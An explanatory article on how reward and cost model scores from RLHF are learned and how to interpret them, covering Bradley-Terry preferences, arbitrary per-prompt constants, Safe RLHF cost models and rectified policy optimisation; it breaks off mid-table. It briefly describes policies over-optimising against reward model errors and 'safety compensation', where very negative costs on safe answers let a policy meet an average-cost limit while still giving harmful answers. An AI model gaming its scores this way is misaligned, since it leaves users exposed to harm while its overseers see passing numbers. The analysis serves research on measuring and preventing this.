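# How to read reward and cost model scores outside their training range

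## How reward and cost scores are learned and what they fix

Reward models and cost models are neural networks that give numerical scores to an AI system's answers. A reward model scores quality, and developers train it to give higher scores to answers people prefer. A cost model scores harm, with higher scores for more harmful answers. Developers use both to train chatbots and to evaluate them. An evaluator might read in a results table that a chatbot's answers have a mean harm cost of −12, and have to decide whether that is good, how good it is, and whether it is twice as good as another system's −6.

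The meaning of a score depends partly on a design decision. In Safe RLHF, a widely used design for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a cost score of zero marks the border between safe and unsafe answers. Most of the rest of the meaning depends on how the network learned to produce its scores. It learned largely from comparisons between answers, which determine less about a score than one might expect.

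### From human choices to a score

Reward and cost scores are learned from a large collection of human choices. A labeller reads a prompt and several answers to it, then picks the best one or ranks them all. People find this easier than giving each answer a mark. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty in schools, where essay marks vary between assessors and even within one assessor's work, and some teachers now only choose the better of two scripts.

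*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes the whole procedure for language models. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of some 33,000 prompts, so each ranking gave between six and 36 pairwise comparisons. The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which the researchers considered high for such a complex task.

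To build the reward model, they took a language model, removed the final layer (the one that produces words), and trained what remained to output a single number for a prompt and an answer. That raw output is the score. The link between scores and human choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that statisticians also use to rate sports teams from match results and products from taste tests. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two answers to the same prompt. The model assumes that

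P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches 1 as A's lead grows. Equivalently, the score difference equals the logarithm of the odds that a labeller prefers A.

Training turns this into a loss, a quantity that the training algorithm tries to make small. For each comparison the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the labeller's actual choice:

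loss = −log P(chosen preferred to rejected) = log(1 + e^(−gap))

where the gap is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's score. A gap of 0 costs 0.69. A gap of 1 in the right direction costs 0.31, and a gap of 1 in the wrong direction costs 1.31. The algorithm adjusts the network's parameters over many thousands of comparisons until the average stops falling or the developers stop the run.

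The formula makes a strong assumption about people's preferences. If A scores 1 higher than B and B scores 1 higher than C, then A must score 2 higher than C, and 88% of labellers must prefer A to C. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) states that, in general, scores can reproduce a set of preferences exactly only if the log odds around every closed loop of comparisons sum to zero. Real preferences may not meet this condition, but developers fit the model anyway. Even when preferences do meet it, the scores may not measure quality. For example, a steady preference among labellers for short answers or familiar formats can meet the condition, and the fitted scores will then reflect that preference.

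### What developers do with the score

In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained, called the policy, writes an answer to a prompt. The reward model scores the answer, and the algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. The method is attractive because a reward model trained on a limited number of human judgements can score any number of new answers, and no human needs to look at them. InstructGPT, for example, used about 31,000 prompts without any human labels at this stage.

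It is also the danger, since the policy can drift towards answers unlike any that the labellers saw. Developers therefore usually add a penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from its starting point. To compute it, take answers from the current policy, divide each answer's probability under that policy by its probability under the starting model, and average the logarithms of these ratios. Suppose the starting model would give a certain answer once in a hundred tries and the trained policy gives it every time. The KL divergence on that prompt is then the natural logarithm of 100, about 4.6. The policy trains on

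score − β × log(probability under policy / probability under starting model)

and the developer picks β. A large β keeps the policy near its starting point and a small one lets it chase the score.

The penalty restrains the policy's movement away from its starting point, whether or not that movement is an improvement. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that the penalty does not correct the reward model's errors, and that developers want the policy to move when the improvement is real. Pushing the policy past the point where true quality stops rising is known as over-optimisation, and that point has to be found by experiment.

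Best-of-n is a simpler way to use a score, and it leaves the policy's parameters unchanged. The developer draws n answers from the policy, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. This also shifts the distribution of answers that users see, but by a limited amount. Eisenstein and colleagues cite an upper bound of log n − (n − 1)/n on the resulting KL divergence, which is about 1.8 for n = 16 and 3.2 for n = 64. Once n is large, each doubling of n raises the bound by about 0.7 and doubles the compute needed.

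The same networks are also used to evaluate policies. Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies against small reward models, then scored them with a larger one. They reported its average score and a win rate, the share of prompts on which the trained policy's answer outscored the starting model's. They worried that the larger model might make the same mistakes as the small ones because it was trained on the same data, so they also used a separate language model to compare the answers. The InstructGPT researchers used their reward model's scores to choose among versions of their fine-tuned model. They also used the scores to pick the winner when two of the researchers spent an hour each trying to write the best introductory text for steering the older GPT-3.

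### A free constant for every prompt

Take a reward model r and add a constant c(x) to the score of every answer to prompt x. The constant may differ from prompt to prompt. For any two answers A and B to the same prompt,

(r(A) + c(x)) − (r(B) + c(x)) = r(A) − r(B)

Adding the same constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt doesn't change the gap between any two of them, so the Bradley-Terry probability and the loss stay the same. Training on comparisons within prompts therefore doesn't determine these constants, which leaves 33,000 of them free in a dataset of 33,000 prompts. The scores have no fixed zero, and they have no shared level across prompts because labellers never compared responses to different prompts, such as a poem and a piece of tax advice.

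*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that, given enough comparisons, the learned score converges to the real reward "up to an additive constant". More data of the same kind therefore does not determine that constant. *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) likens using one Bradley-Terry scale for all kinds of query to using a single rating system for chess, Go and poker. Chess ratings work because chains of games connect the players, but no such chain connects a chess player to a poker player.

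A small invented example shows how much room this leaves. The two reward models below score two answers to each of two prompts.

| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1, answer A | 2 | −12 |
| Prompt 1, answer B | 1 | −13 |
| Prompt 2, answer C | 0.5 | 20.5 |
| Prompt 2, answer D | −1.5 | 18.5 |

Both models score A 1 point higher than B and C 2 points higher than D. They make identical predictions about every comparison within a prompt, so they have the same loss and no test set of such comparisons could distinguish them. Yet an evaluator who keeps the top half of the answers gets A and B from Model 1, and C and D from Model 2. Answer A scores 2 on one model and −12 on the other, and neither score is more correct.

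Adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores matters little for training, which may be why the field tolerated these arbitrary constants for so long. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves that two reward functions that differ only by a function of the prompt imply the same preferences and the same optimal policy under a KL penalty. The constant adds the same amount to the expected score whatever the policy answers, so it cannot favour one answer over another. It doesn't affect best-of-n selection or win rates either. The difference between two policies' mean scores is also unaffected if both policies answered the same prompts, because each prompt's constant cancels in the subtraction. A single policy's mean score still includes the constants.

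Eisenstein and colleagues encountered the problem when they combined several reward models into an ensemble. If each model's scores for a prompt are shifted by a different constant, the median or minimum of those scores is meaningless.

The per-prompt constants are large in practice. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) examined six public reward models on HelpSteer2, a set of answers with human ratings. Differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variation in the models' scores, but for a share indistinguishable from zero in the human ratings of the same material. They also set a score threshold that kept 30% of answers on one part of an older dataset, HelpSteer. The same threshold kept 26% to 35% of answers on the other part, but 46% to 60% on HelpSteer2 for five of the six models. Three of the six had learned from ratings of single answers, so the freedom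 in the Bradley-Terry loss cannot fully explain these results.

The level of a score can still carry information about quality. One network scores the answers to all prompts, so what it has learned about good answers in general can affect the level as well as the gaps. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this on HelpSteer, where people rated the answers to some prompts higher than the answers to others. They subtracted from each score the average score of reference answers to the same prompt, which preserves every ranking within a prompt. The answers then selected across prompts were worse for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a helpfulness scale from 0 to 4. The level therefore held some information about quality, although the comparisons did not require it to, and an evaluator cannot tell from the score alone how much it holds.

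The level can also include unwanted effects. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) sampled 16 answers per prompt and used a public reward model to score identical answers under two prompts that differed only in a demographic attribute. The answers got systematically higher scores under the prompts that mentioned a white or a male person. A uniform shift of this kind does not affect a loss that compares answers only within a prompt. The measured shift was not perfectly uniform, since its size depended on which of the two prompts had produced the answer.

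Developers often choose a zero by convention. For InstructGPT, the researchers shifted all scores by one amount so that answers written by their labellers averaged 0. This moves the whole scale and leaves the differences in level between prompts where they were. A second convention works prompt by prompt. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) describes a reward model for mathematical reasoning trained with the loss

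−log P(chosen preferred to rejected) + λ × (r(chosen) + r(rejected))²

and Eisenstein and colleagues used a similar penalty for their ensembles. The added term pulls the sum of the two scores towards zero, so the midpoint of each compared pair tends to sit there. That settles the constant, but the resulting zero has an odd meaning. A pair of excellent answers and a pair of dreadful ones will both straddle it. To give zero a meaning outside the comparisons, developers need labels on single answers, such as ratings or safe/unsafe marks.

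### What sets the size of a unit

None of this changes the gap between two scores for the same prompt, and the Bradley-Terry formula converts that gap into odds.

| Score gap | Odds in favour of the higher-scored answer | Share of labellers who would choose it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73.1% |
| 2 | 7.4 to 1 | 88.1% |
| 5 | 148 to 1 | 99.3% |
| 10 | 22,026 to 1 | 99.995% |

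The table describes how much labellers agree. Suppose 73 out of 100 labellers prefer A to B. The best-fitting score gap is then 1. If 95 out of 100 labellers on a more careful panel prefer A, the gap for the same two answers is 2.9. The size of the gap therefore depends on how consistent the labellers are, and a reward model trained on consistent labels will spread its scores more widely than one trained on inconsistent labels.

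The InstructGPT figures give a rough idea of how large score gaps usually are. Labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If every pair were equally hard, each labeller would pick the more popular answer about 84% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 1.6. A second group of labellers, who had produced none of the training data, agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, which gives a gap of 1.9 under the same assumption. Real pairs vary in difficulty, so some gaps will be much larger and others close to zero, but the typical comparison in such data probably has a gap of one or two.

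Most datasets contain only one opinion on each pair, which shows which option the labeller preferred but not how strongly. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) give the example of a person who chooses apples over oranges and bananas over grapes, without revealing which preference is stronger. The network has to infer strength by generalising between comparisons, for instance from how often labellers disagreed about similar pairs. Kaufmann and colleagues propose adding outside evidence of strength, such as how quickly the labeller decided. On synthetic data, their method matched ordinary Bradley-Terry training with 61% to 83% as many comparisons. Even a ranking of preferences by strength determines the underlying scale only up to a linear transformation, so its zero and unit remain a matter of choice.

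Unlike the constant, the unit of the scores matters in training, because β in the KL penalty sets how much score is subtracted for a given amount of divergence. A developer who switches to a reward model whose score gaps are all twice as large, and leaves β unchanged, has in effect halved the penalty. Best-of-n is unaffected because it uses only the order of the scores.

The scores have no fixed unit when the labels are so consistent that the network can order the answers to match every comparison in the dataset. Statisticians call such data separable. Doubling all the scores then doubles every gap and lowers the loss on every comparison, however large the scores already are, so no finite set of scores is best. In practice the growth slows as the gaps widen, because the gradient of the loss with respect to the scores is proportional to the probability the formula still gives to the wrong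 choice, which is about 0.27 at a gap of 1 and 0.00005 at a gap of 10. The final gaps therefore depend on when the developers stop training and how strongly they penalise large values.

A Gaussian prior, which Jayasinghe and colleagues use in their work on essay ranking, is one such penalty. It treats scores far from zero as improbable in advance. If answer A beats answer B in all ten comparisons, the best-fitting gap between their scores is infinite without a penalty. With a prior whose standard deviation is 1, the most probable gap is about 2.1, which gives A odds of about 8 to 1. With a standard deviation of 10, the gap is about 5.8 and the odds are about 340 to 1. The difference comes entirely from the analyst's choice of standard deviation, since the comparison data are the same.

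The penalty on the sum of two scores fixes the midpoint of a pair, but it does not limit the gap between the scores in an isolated pair. Scores of 50 and −50 sum to zero, as do 1 and −1. The penalty starts to limit the gaps only when labellers have compared three or more answers to the same prompt with one another, because every pair among three scores can sum to zero only if all three are zero.

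Ordinary preference data is unlikely to confirm a gap of 10. At a true gap of 10, labellers would prefer the lower-scoring response about once in 22,000 comparisons. If every one of InstructGPT's 33,000 prompts had contributed one such pair, the expected number of reversals in the entire dataset would be one or two. Labellers also make mistakes. If they click the wrong answer once in a hundred times, even a unanimous preference shows up as 99 to 1, and the largest gap the labels can support is 4.6, however many labels there are.

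Gaps of 10 are therefore not observed directly, but they can come from separable data or from adding smaller gaps. If six answers form a chain in which each scores 2 above the next, the first scores 10 above the last, even though no labeller has compared those two. The accuracy of that total depends on the assumption that log odds add up along a chain. The analysis in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* supports collecting comparisons between answers that are fairly close in reward, because the estimate becomes unstable as the probability of a preference nears 0 or 1.

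Small gaps can be just as hard to read. In NVIDIA's worked example for one of its reward models, the question is "What is 1+1?". The answer "1+1=2" scores −3.28125 and "1+1=3" scores −4.28125. The correct answer's negative score is harmless because the zero is arbitrary. The gap is exactly 1, which, read as log odds, would mean that 27% of people prefer the wrong sum. NVIDIA combined Bradley-Terry training with regression on ratings, so the log-odds reading may not apply to this model, but a user couldn't tell that from the two scores alone. NVIDIA does warn on the same page that a higher score means higher quality only among answers to the same prompt.

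### One greeting, seven scores

The PKU-Alignment team, which built the Beaver models for Safe RLHF, has published several reward and cost models and shows the same example on each model's page. The user writes "hello" and the assistant replies "Hello! How can I help you today?". According to the pages for *Beaver's Reward Model*, the reply scores −11.4375 with version 1.0, 1.8203 with version 2.0 and 10.75 with version 3.0.

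The 22-unit rise in the greeting's score between the first version and the third does not mean the greeting improved. The spread in scores may come partly from different constants, partly from different units, and partly from real changes in what the networks learned. We cannot separate these causes with only one answer. Scoring a second answer to the same prompt with all three models would at least let us compare the gap between the two answers' scores across models.

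The cost models also score the same greeting differently. PKU-Alignment reports a cost of −10.75 for version 1.0, close to the −12 in the evaluator's table. It reports −9.4375 for version 2.0 of *Beaver's Cost Model* and −7.6562 for a "unified" model. For version 3.0 the cost is 0.4023, slightly on the unsafe side of zero.

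## What a negative harm cost says

Unlike the greeting's reward scores, its cost scores have a zero with a definite meaning. Zero marks the border between safe and unsafe, which comes from labellers marking each answer as safe or unsafe, in addition to comparing answers with one another.

### How labels give the scale a zero

To build the cost models for their Beaver chatbots, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2024, *Safe RLHF*) drew three to six answers to each prompt from the policy they were training. Labellers checked each answer against 14 categories of harm, including hate speech, financial crime and self-harm, and marked it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. The labellers then ranked the answers in pairs, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

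In the paper's example, a user asks for help becoming a serial killer. One answer refuses and the other starts to give instructions. The instructions rank higher for helpfulness, the refusal ranks higher for harmlessness, and only the refusal is labeled "safe".

The reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings in the usual way. The cost model learns from the harm rankings and the labels together. Write C(A) for the cost of answer A, and let s(A) be +1 if the labeller marked A harmful and −1 if the labeller marked it safe. For a pair in which labellers ranked A as more harmful than B, the loss is

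log(1 + e^(−(C(A) − C(B)))) + log(1 + e^(−s(A) × C(A))) + log(1 + e^(−s(B) × C(B)))

The first term is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, with "more harmful" in place of "better". The other two are sign terms, each of which is small when the cost's sign matches the label and large when it doesn't.

Suppose the serial killer instructions have a cost of 2 and the refusal a cost of −3. The ranking term is then 0.007, and the sign terms are 0.127 for the instructions and 0.049 for the refusal. Adding 4 to both costs doesn't change the ranking term, but it raises the refusal's cost to 1 and its sign term to 1.313.

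Dai and colleagues justify the sign terms by imagining, for every prompt, an answer on the border between safe and harmful, with a cost of zero. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that an answer A with cost C(A) is more harmful than this borderline answer is 1 / (1 + e^(−C(A))). Labeling A "harmful" then counts as judging it more harmful than the borderline answer, and labeling it "safe" counts as judging it less harmful. The formula uses only the borderline answer's cost, so nobody has to write the answer itself.

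The cost can then be read literally as the log odds that a labeller would call the answer harmful. This assumes that checking an answer against a list of 14 categories works like comparing two answers, and that labellers are equally consistent at both. If they apply the checklist more consistently than they rank answers, widely spread costs fit the labels better and closely spaced costs fit the rankings better, but the model has to use one scale for both.

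To help the model generalise better and make training more stable, Dai and colleagues also added a penalty on large scores from the second of their three training rounds. The penalty is 0.01 times the average squared cost of the training answers. The table compares it with the sign term for an answer that labellers marked safe.

| Cost | Harmful answers, if the cost is read as log odds | Sign term for a "safe" label | 0.01 × cost² |
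|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 2 | 0.693 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 in 3.7 | 0.313 | 0.01 |
| −3 | 1 in 21 | 0.049 | 0.09 |
| −5 | 1 in 149 | 0.007 | 0.25 |
| −10 | 1 in 22,000 | 0.00005 | 1.00 |
| −12 | 1 in 163,000 | 0.000006 | 1.44 |

Lowering a safe answer's cost from −5 to −10 reduces its sign term by less than 0.007 but raises the penalty by 0.75. If the model had only the safe label to fit, the best cost would be around −3. Yet PKU-Alignment reports −9.4375 for the greeting with version 2.0. If that is the second-round model, the lower cost must come from the rankings or from how the network generalises, because the penalty applies only to answers in the training data.

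### Costs that count damage

The word "cost" comes from safe reinforcement learning, a field that developed around robots and control systems, where it usually means something different. An agent collects rewards and incurs costs as it acts. The designer sets a limit on total cost, and a policy is acceptable if its expected total stays within that limit. For a delivery robot, the designer might assign a cost of 1 to each collision and allow 25 collisions in a thousand trips. *Safety through feedback in constrained RL* uses a similar scheme, in which every state has a binary cost marking it as safe or unsafe, and an algorithm infers these costs from people's judgements of stretches of behaviour.

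On the cost scale that Dai and colleagues use, zero is the point where "safe" and "unsafe" are equally likely, and a clearly harmless answer ought to be negative. This is consistent with constrained reinforcement learning, the framework they borrowed, in which a cost function may take any real value. But someone used to costs that count events, such as collisions, could easily misread the scale, because a count cannot fall below zero and zero is the best possible result.

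A cost of −12 therefore means that the cost model classified an answer as safe, not that the answer prevented or repaired 12 units of harm. When a developer averages costs, a greeting at −10.75 can offset the cost of a harmful answer, even though the greeting does nothing for anyone that answer hurt.

### How often the sign is right

Dai and colleagues tested each round's cost model on held-out data, along with a "unified" model trained on data from all three rounds. The table gives their results. The last column is the share of safe answers in the pairs labelled in each round, calculated from their counts of safe and unsafe answers.

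| Cost model | Correct order of two answers | Correct sign | Safe answers in that round's pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 74.47% | 95.62% | 49% |
| Round 2 | 76.07% | 84.54% | 70% |
| Round 3 | 74.17% | 85.88% | 89% |
| Unified | 70.44% | 85.83% | – |

The first-round result is impressive because safe and unsafe answers were about equally common, so guessing would have been right about half the time. The later figures are harder to judge. If the third-round test data had the same mix as that round's labelled pairs, a rule that called every answer safe would have scored 89% and beaten the cost model. The unified model's score of 85.83%, which means it got the sign wrong about one time in seven, is more informative because Dai and colleagues tested that model on balanced data.

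The task probably became harder after the first round. The team added prompts from red-teaming, in which researchers try to provoke harmful answers, with 464 in the second round and 636 in the third. The answers also came from policies that had already been through safety training, so fewer answers were blatantly harmful.

The ranking of two answers is less reliable than the sign of the cost. The team says it typically considers accuracy above 75% acceptable for a reward or cost model, and three of the four ranking accuracies fall short.

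To find out what the sign terms contribute, Dai and colleagues trained a model on the first-round harm rankings alone. It ordered 69.5% of pairs correctly but matched only 55.4% of the safety labels. Rankings alone don't fix a zero, so poor accuracy at zero was expected. But the costs of safe and unsafe answers also overlapped so much that the researchers could find no other workable threshold. The sign terms also seem to have improved the ranking, which was 5 points more accurate with them.

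The rankings also helped. When the researchers replaced the cost model with the raw output of a plain safety classifier, policy training improved harmlessness much less.

The best evidence that the sign is informative comes from people's judgements of the trained policies. Labellers marked 53.08% of answers from the starting model, Alpaca-7B, as harmful, compared with 2.45% after three rounds of Safe RLHF. The test prompts covered all 14 harm categories and included public prompts kept out of training, along with a tenth of the prompts from each red-teaming phase. Since people judged the answers, the policy could not have achieved this drop merely by exploiting flaws in the cost model.

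However, this was a test of the whole procedure. In each round the team collected new labels, trained a new cost model, and used a small human evaluation to help decide which version of the policy to keep. The labellers also gave only yes-or-no verdicts, so the result can't show whether answers at −10 were less harmful than answers at −5.

People also compared the policies' answers side by side, and the researchers turned the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. The final policy gained 238 points for harmlessness over Alpaca-7B, which corresponds to winning about 80% of comparisons, or a gap of 1.4 in log odds. So a fall in harmful answers from about half to one in forty amounted to a gap of 1.4 in people's comparisons. By contrast, the cost model's scores for the first-round test answers are spread over a plot that runs from −20 to 20.

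### Is −10 safer than −5?

An evaluator can call an answer at −10 safer than one at −5 only if both costs come from the same version of the same model, as the greeting's scores show. If the answers belong to different prompts, their scores must also be measured from the same baseline.

The labels only partly set a shared level for costs across prompts. When a prompt has both harmful and harmless answers, the labels constrain its costs from both sides. But when all the answers to a prompt are harmless, subtracting 5 from each of their costs leaves the ranking terms unchanged and makes the sign terms slightly smaller, so the loss improves. Only the squared penalty counters this, and the first-round model had none. Cost models therefore still have a free constant for each harmless prompt, as reward models do for every prompt, except that it can't raise the costs above zero.

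As the policy improved, the share of labelled pairs in which both answers were safe rose from 41% in the first round to 83% in the third. If the scores for one harmless prompt's answers cluster around −10 and those for another's around −5, the difference may have nothing to do with harm.

The evaluator might instead treat how far a cost falls below zero as a measure of confidence. Read literally, a cost of −10 means about one harmful answer in 22,000. Ruling out a higher rate with 95% confidence would take about 66,000 labelled answers of that kind, with none labelled harmful. Dai and colleagues used about 15,800 prompts over the three rounds, and their pair counts imply about four answers per prompt, so they had only some 60,000 answers of all kinds.

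Labelling errors further limit how negative a cost the data can support. The researchers checked at least a tenth of each batch of labels and accepted the batch if they agreed with at least 90% of the sample. As with score gaps, if 1% of the labels on plainly safe answers are wrong, the data cannot support a cost below −4.6. If 10% are wrong, the limit is −2.2. A cost of −10 therefore comes from the network and its training loss, and nobody has measured the rate it implies.

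Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, later had human experts review answers that the Safe RLHF cost model had classified as safe. The experts judged 8 of 94 answers from the Safe RLHF policy to be unsafe (8.5%), and 13 of 230 from a competing policy that Pandit and colleagues had trained (5.7%). These error rates correspond to costs of −2.4 and −2.8. The paper doesn't break the errors down by cost, so answers at −10 may have had a lower error rate than average, but nothing in the test suggests a rate near one in 22,000.

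Costs are simpler to compare when both answers belong to the same prompt, because the cost model was trained on rankings of such answers. The answer with the lower cost is then a reasonable guess at which one labellers would rank as less harmful. Over all pairs, that guess was right 70% to 76% of the time. It is probably right less often when both answers are safe, because any model that gets the signs of the costs right will correctly order a pair with one safe and one unsafe answer.

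It is also unclear what labellers compare when neither answer is harmful. Given two cake recipes, a labeller might prefer the one with a warning about hot ovens, the more polite one, or the better recipe. Dai and colleagues found in early consultations that labellers could have trouble with the artificial separation of helpfulness from harmlessness, so they wrote guides with examples. The paper gives no rule for ranking two answers free of risk in all 14 categories.

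When the team used GPT-4 to judge harmlessness, they told it that once an answer satisfies the safety criteria, "it has to try to bring more helpful information". GPT-4's harmlessness ratings therefore partly measure helpfulness for answers that are already safe. Labellers may also have favoured more helpful answers among the safe ones, or they may have done the opposite and treated the most cautious answer as the safest.

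Annotators agreed on safety only 66.53% of the time, which corresponds to a cost gap of about 1.3 if every pair of responses is equally hard to judge.

A gap much larger than 1.3 can arise from almost no evidence. If a single labeller marks two harmless answers to one prompt as safe and ranks the second as more harmful, the loss is smallest when the costs are about −5.5 and −2.5, with the squared penalty at 0.01 and averaged over the two answers. Read literally, that gap of 3 would mean that 95% of labellers agree with the ranking, but only one labeller was asked.

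Better labels could make the distances between positive costs, which indicate harm, more meaningful. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) describes a dataset in which people and an AI system jointly labelled the severity of harm to make the labels more consistent. A minor insult and a bomb recipe could then have different positive costs because their labelled severity differs. Severity labels don't make distances between negative costs more meaningful, because there is no harm to grade below zero.

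### Can rankings push a safe answer above zero?

Pandit and colleagues argue that a safe answer's cost may not end up below zero, because the rankings outnumber the labels. Five answers to a prompt have five labels but form ten pairs, and k answers form k(k − 1)/2 pairs. If labellers keep ranking a safe answer as more harmful than even safer ones, each comparison pushes its cost up, and enough of them make the cost positive.

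In their example, a very safe answer has a fixed cost of C1 = −0.9, and a slightly less safe answer has a cost C2 that training can adjust. There are N comparisons that rank the second answer as more harmful, and K labels that mark it as safe. The part of the loss that depends on C2 is

N × log(1 + e^(−(C2 − C1))) + K × log(1 + e^(C2))

and it is smallest when

N / K = (1 + e^(C2 − C1)) / (1 + e^(−C2))

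When C2 = 0.1, the right-hand side is about 1.95. With five answers, N / K = 10/5 = 2, so the best cost for this safe answer is slightly above 0.1, on the unsafe side. C2 crosses zero at N / K = 1.73.

The algebra is correct, but the example doesn't count the labels as Dai and colleagues do. In their printed loss, every pair has one ranking term and two sign terms, one for each answer. An answer that appears in four pairs therefore has its label counted four times. For every comparison that pushes C2 up there is also a sign term that pushes it down, so N / K is 1 however many answers there are. The equation then reduces to C2 − C1 = −C2, which gives

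C2 = C1 / 2 = −0.45

and the answer stays safe.

The same holds for any negative value of C1. When C2 is zero, the sign term pushes C2 down with a strength of 0.5, and a comparison with an answer at a negative cost pushes it up with a strength of less than 0.5, so the balance point must be below zero. This does not hold when the labels contradict the rankings. If a labeller marks an answer safe but ranks it as more harmful than an answer with a positive cost, the upward push at zero is stronger than the downward push.

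The objection does hold for a loss that counts each answer's label only once, and three answers are enough. If the second answer has a single label marking it as safe but ranks as more harmful than two others with costs fixed at −0.9, the cost that minimizes its loss is about 0.12. With four such comparisons, it is about 0.70. A developer could create this imbalance without noticing by training on comparisons and labels in separate batches or by giving the ranking term extra weight.

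Even then, the result depends on holding C1 at −0.9. If training can adjust both costs, the rankings and the labels don't conflict. Costs of −20 and −10 put the two answers in the right order and on the right side of zero, with a loss near zero under either way of counting. Unless a penalty or the limits of the network prevent it, the rankings are then more likely to push the safest answers far below zero than to push the others above it. This could be one source of costs like −12.

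Pandit and colleagues also give a numerical example in which the Safe RLHF loss is large (12.2) for a pair that the model has already ordered correctly, with costs of −0.92 for the safe answer and 2.61 for the unsafe one. But they put the safe answer in the position that Dai and colleagues' formula reserves for the more harmful one. With the answers in the correct positions, the loss is only 0.44, and even with them reversed, it is about 4, not 12.2.

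Their experiments are harder to dismiss. They took 1,000 answers from the Safe RLHF policy, and the Safe RLHF cost model classified only 94 as safe. Human experts confirmed at least 714 as safe under a strict standard, which counts any content that could assist malicious use as unsafe whatever the user's intent. The cost model must therefore have given at least 620 safe answers a positive cost, marking them as unsafe, so its accuracy on this set was at most 38%.

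It did no better on XSTest, a public set of 450 prompts that mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that sound alarming. Pandit and colleagues report that it got 32 results right on the Safe RLHF policy's answers, while human judges got 400. PKU-Alignment reports a version 3.0 cost of 0.4023 for the greeting "Hello! How can I help you today?", which is the same kind of error because it amounts to a 60% chance that the greeting is harmful.

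These results fit the prediction that safe answers end up above zero, but they don't show that rankings are the cause. Pandit and colleagues also blame the cost model's sensitivity to alarming words. Whatever the cause, the 85.83% sign accuracy that Dai and colleagues measured did not hold for these answers.

As a remedy, Pandit and colleagues drop the rankings and train a cost model that outputs a probability, using only safe and unsafe labels. Human judges compared the resulting policy with the Safe RLHF policy on 1,172 prompts and found the new policy's answers more harmless on 677 and less harmless on 455. But Pandit and colleagues also changed how the policy handles the safety limit, and they leave separating the two effects to future work. Dai and colleagues changed only the source of the costs in their comparison with a plain safety classifier, and the version with rankings did better.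 The classifiers in the two studies learned from different data, so it is still unclear whether the rankings are worth keeping.

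## How very negative costs hide harmful answers in an average

Developers who train a policy against a cost model usually set a limit on its average cost, and do not require every answer to be safe. In Safe RLHF, the policy has to maximise its average reward, less the KL penalty, subject to

average of C(A) ≤ d

The average covers the policy's answers to the training prompts, and the threshold d is normally zero. To enforce the limit, the algorithm trains the policy on reward − λ × cost. It raises the multiplier λ while the average cost is above d and lowers it once the average is below d.

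Costs have no lower limit, so under this formula, lowering a harmless answer's cost from −5 to −10 reduces the average as much as lowering a harmful answer's cost from 5 to 0. Once enough harmless answers have very negative costs, the average meets the threshold, λ falls, and training shifts back toward helpfulness while some answers are still harmful.

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, a policy answers two prompts, with costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, so the policy meets the constraint even though its second answer is unsafe. They call such a policy "expected safe" and reserve "critically safe" for policies whose answers all have costs of zero or below.

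Very negative costs can also reverse a comparison between systems. Suppose two systems answer the same 100 prompts. System A gives 90 harmless answers that score −12 and 10 harmful ones that score 8, for a mean of −10. System B gives 100 harmless answers that score −4. An evaluator who compares means will pick A, even though a tenth of its answers are harmful and none of B's are. A would still have the lower mean with as many as 39 harmful answers, and would still meet a threshold of zero with 60.

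A's lead also depends on the least reliable part of the scale, since the labels provide little information about how far below zero a harmless answer should score. If another cost model scored every safe answer at −3 and left the harmful ones at 8, A's mean would be −1.9 and B's would be −3. The ranking would reverse even though every answer stayed on the same side of zero.

### Counting only the positive costs

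Peng and colleagues propose rectified policy optimisation (RePO), which replaces every negative cost with zero before averaging. In the two-prompt example, the costs −10 and 5 average to −2.5, so a penalty on the average would be zero. Replacing −10 with 0 first raises the average to 2.5, so the penalty is no longer zero. After this replacement, the average can be zero only if no answer has a positive cost, so the constraint applies to each answer separately.

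The algorithm splits each batch of answers by cost. When an answer's cost is at or below zero, the algorithm trains the policy on reward alone, so making a safe answer's cost more negative has no benefit. It trains the policy on reward minus λ times cost for answers with a cost above zero. The multiplier λ can rise to a cap but never falls.

To test for safety compensation, the researchers chose three sets of training prompts. The mean cost of Alpaca-7B's answers was above zero on the first set, close to zero on the second and below zero on the third. In the third set, nearly half the answers were unsafe although the mean already met the constraint. The researchers trained the policy five times with each method, using batches of 128 answers. Late in training, about a third of the answers in each batch were still unsafe when the policy was trained with the mean constraint, compared with only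 a few when it was trained with RePO.

They also compared finished policies built from Alpaca-7B and Llama3.2-3B. One of the baselines, SACPO, trains directly on preferences in two stages, one for helpfulness and one for safety. The mean cost and the first safety column in the table come from the Beaver cost model's scores for answers to PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts. GPT-4o judged answers to 100 of those prompts and to four other prompt sets, which cover physical safety, hate speech, controversial topics and malicious instructions.

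| Policy | Mean cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4o (100 PKU-SafeRLHF prompts) | Safe, by GPT-4o (all five sets) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before training | 6.24 | 44.0% | 48% | 23.7% |
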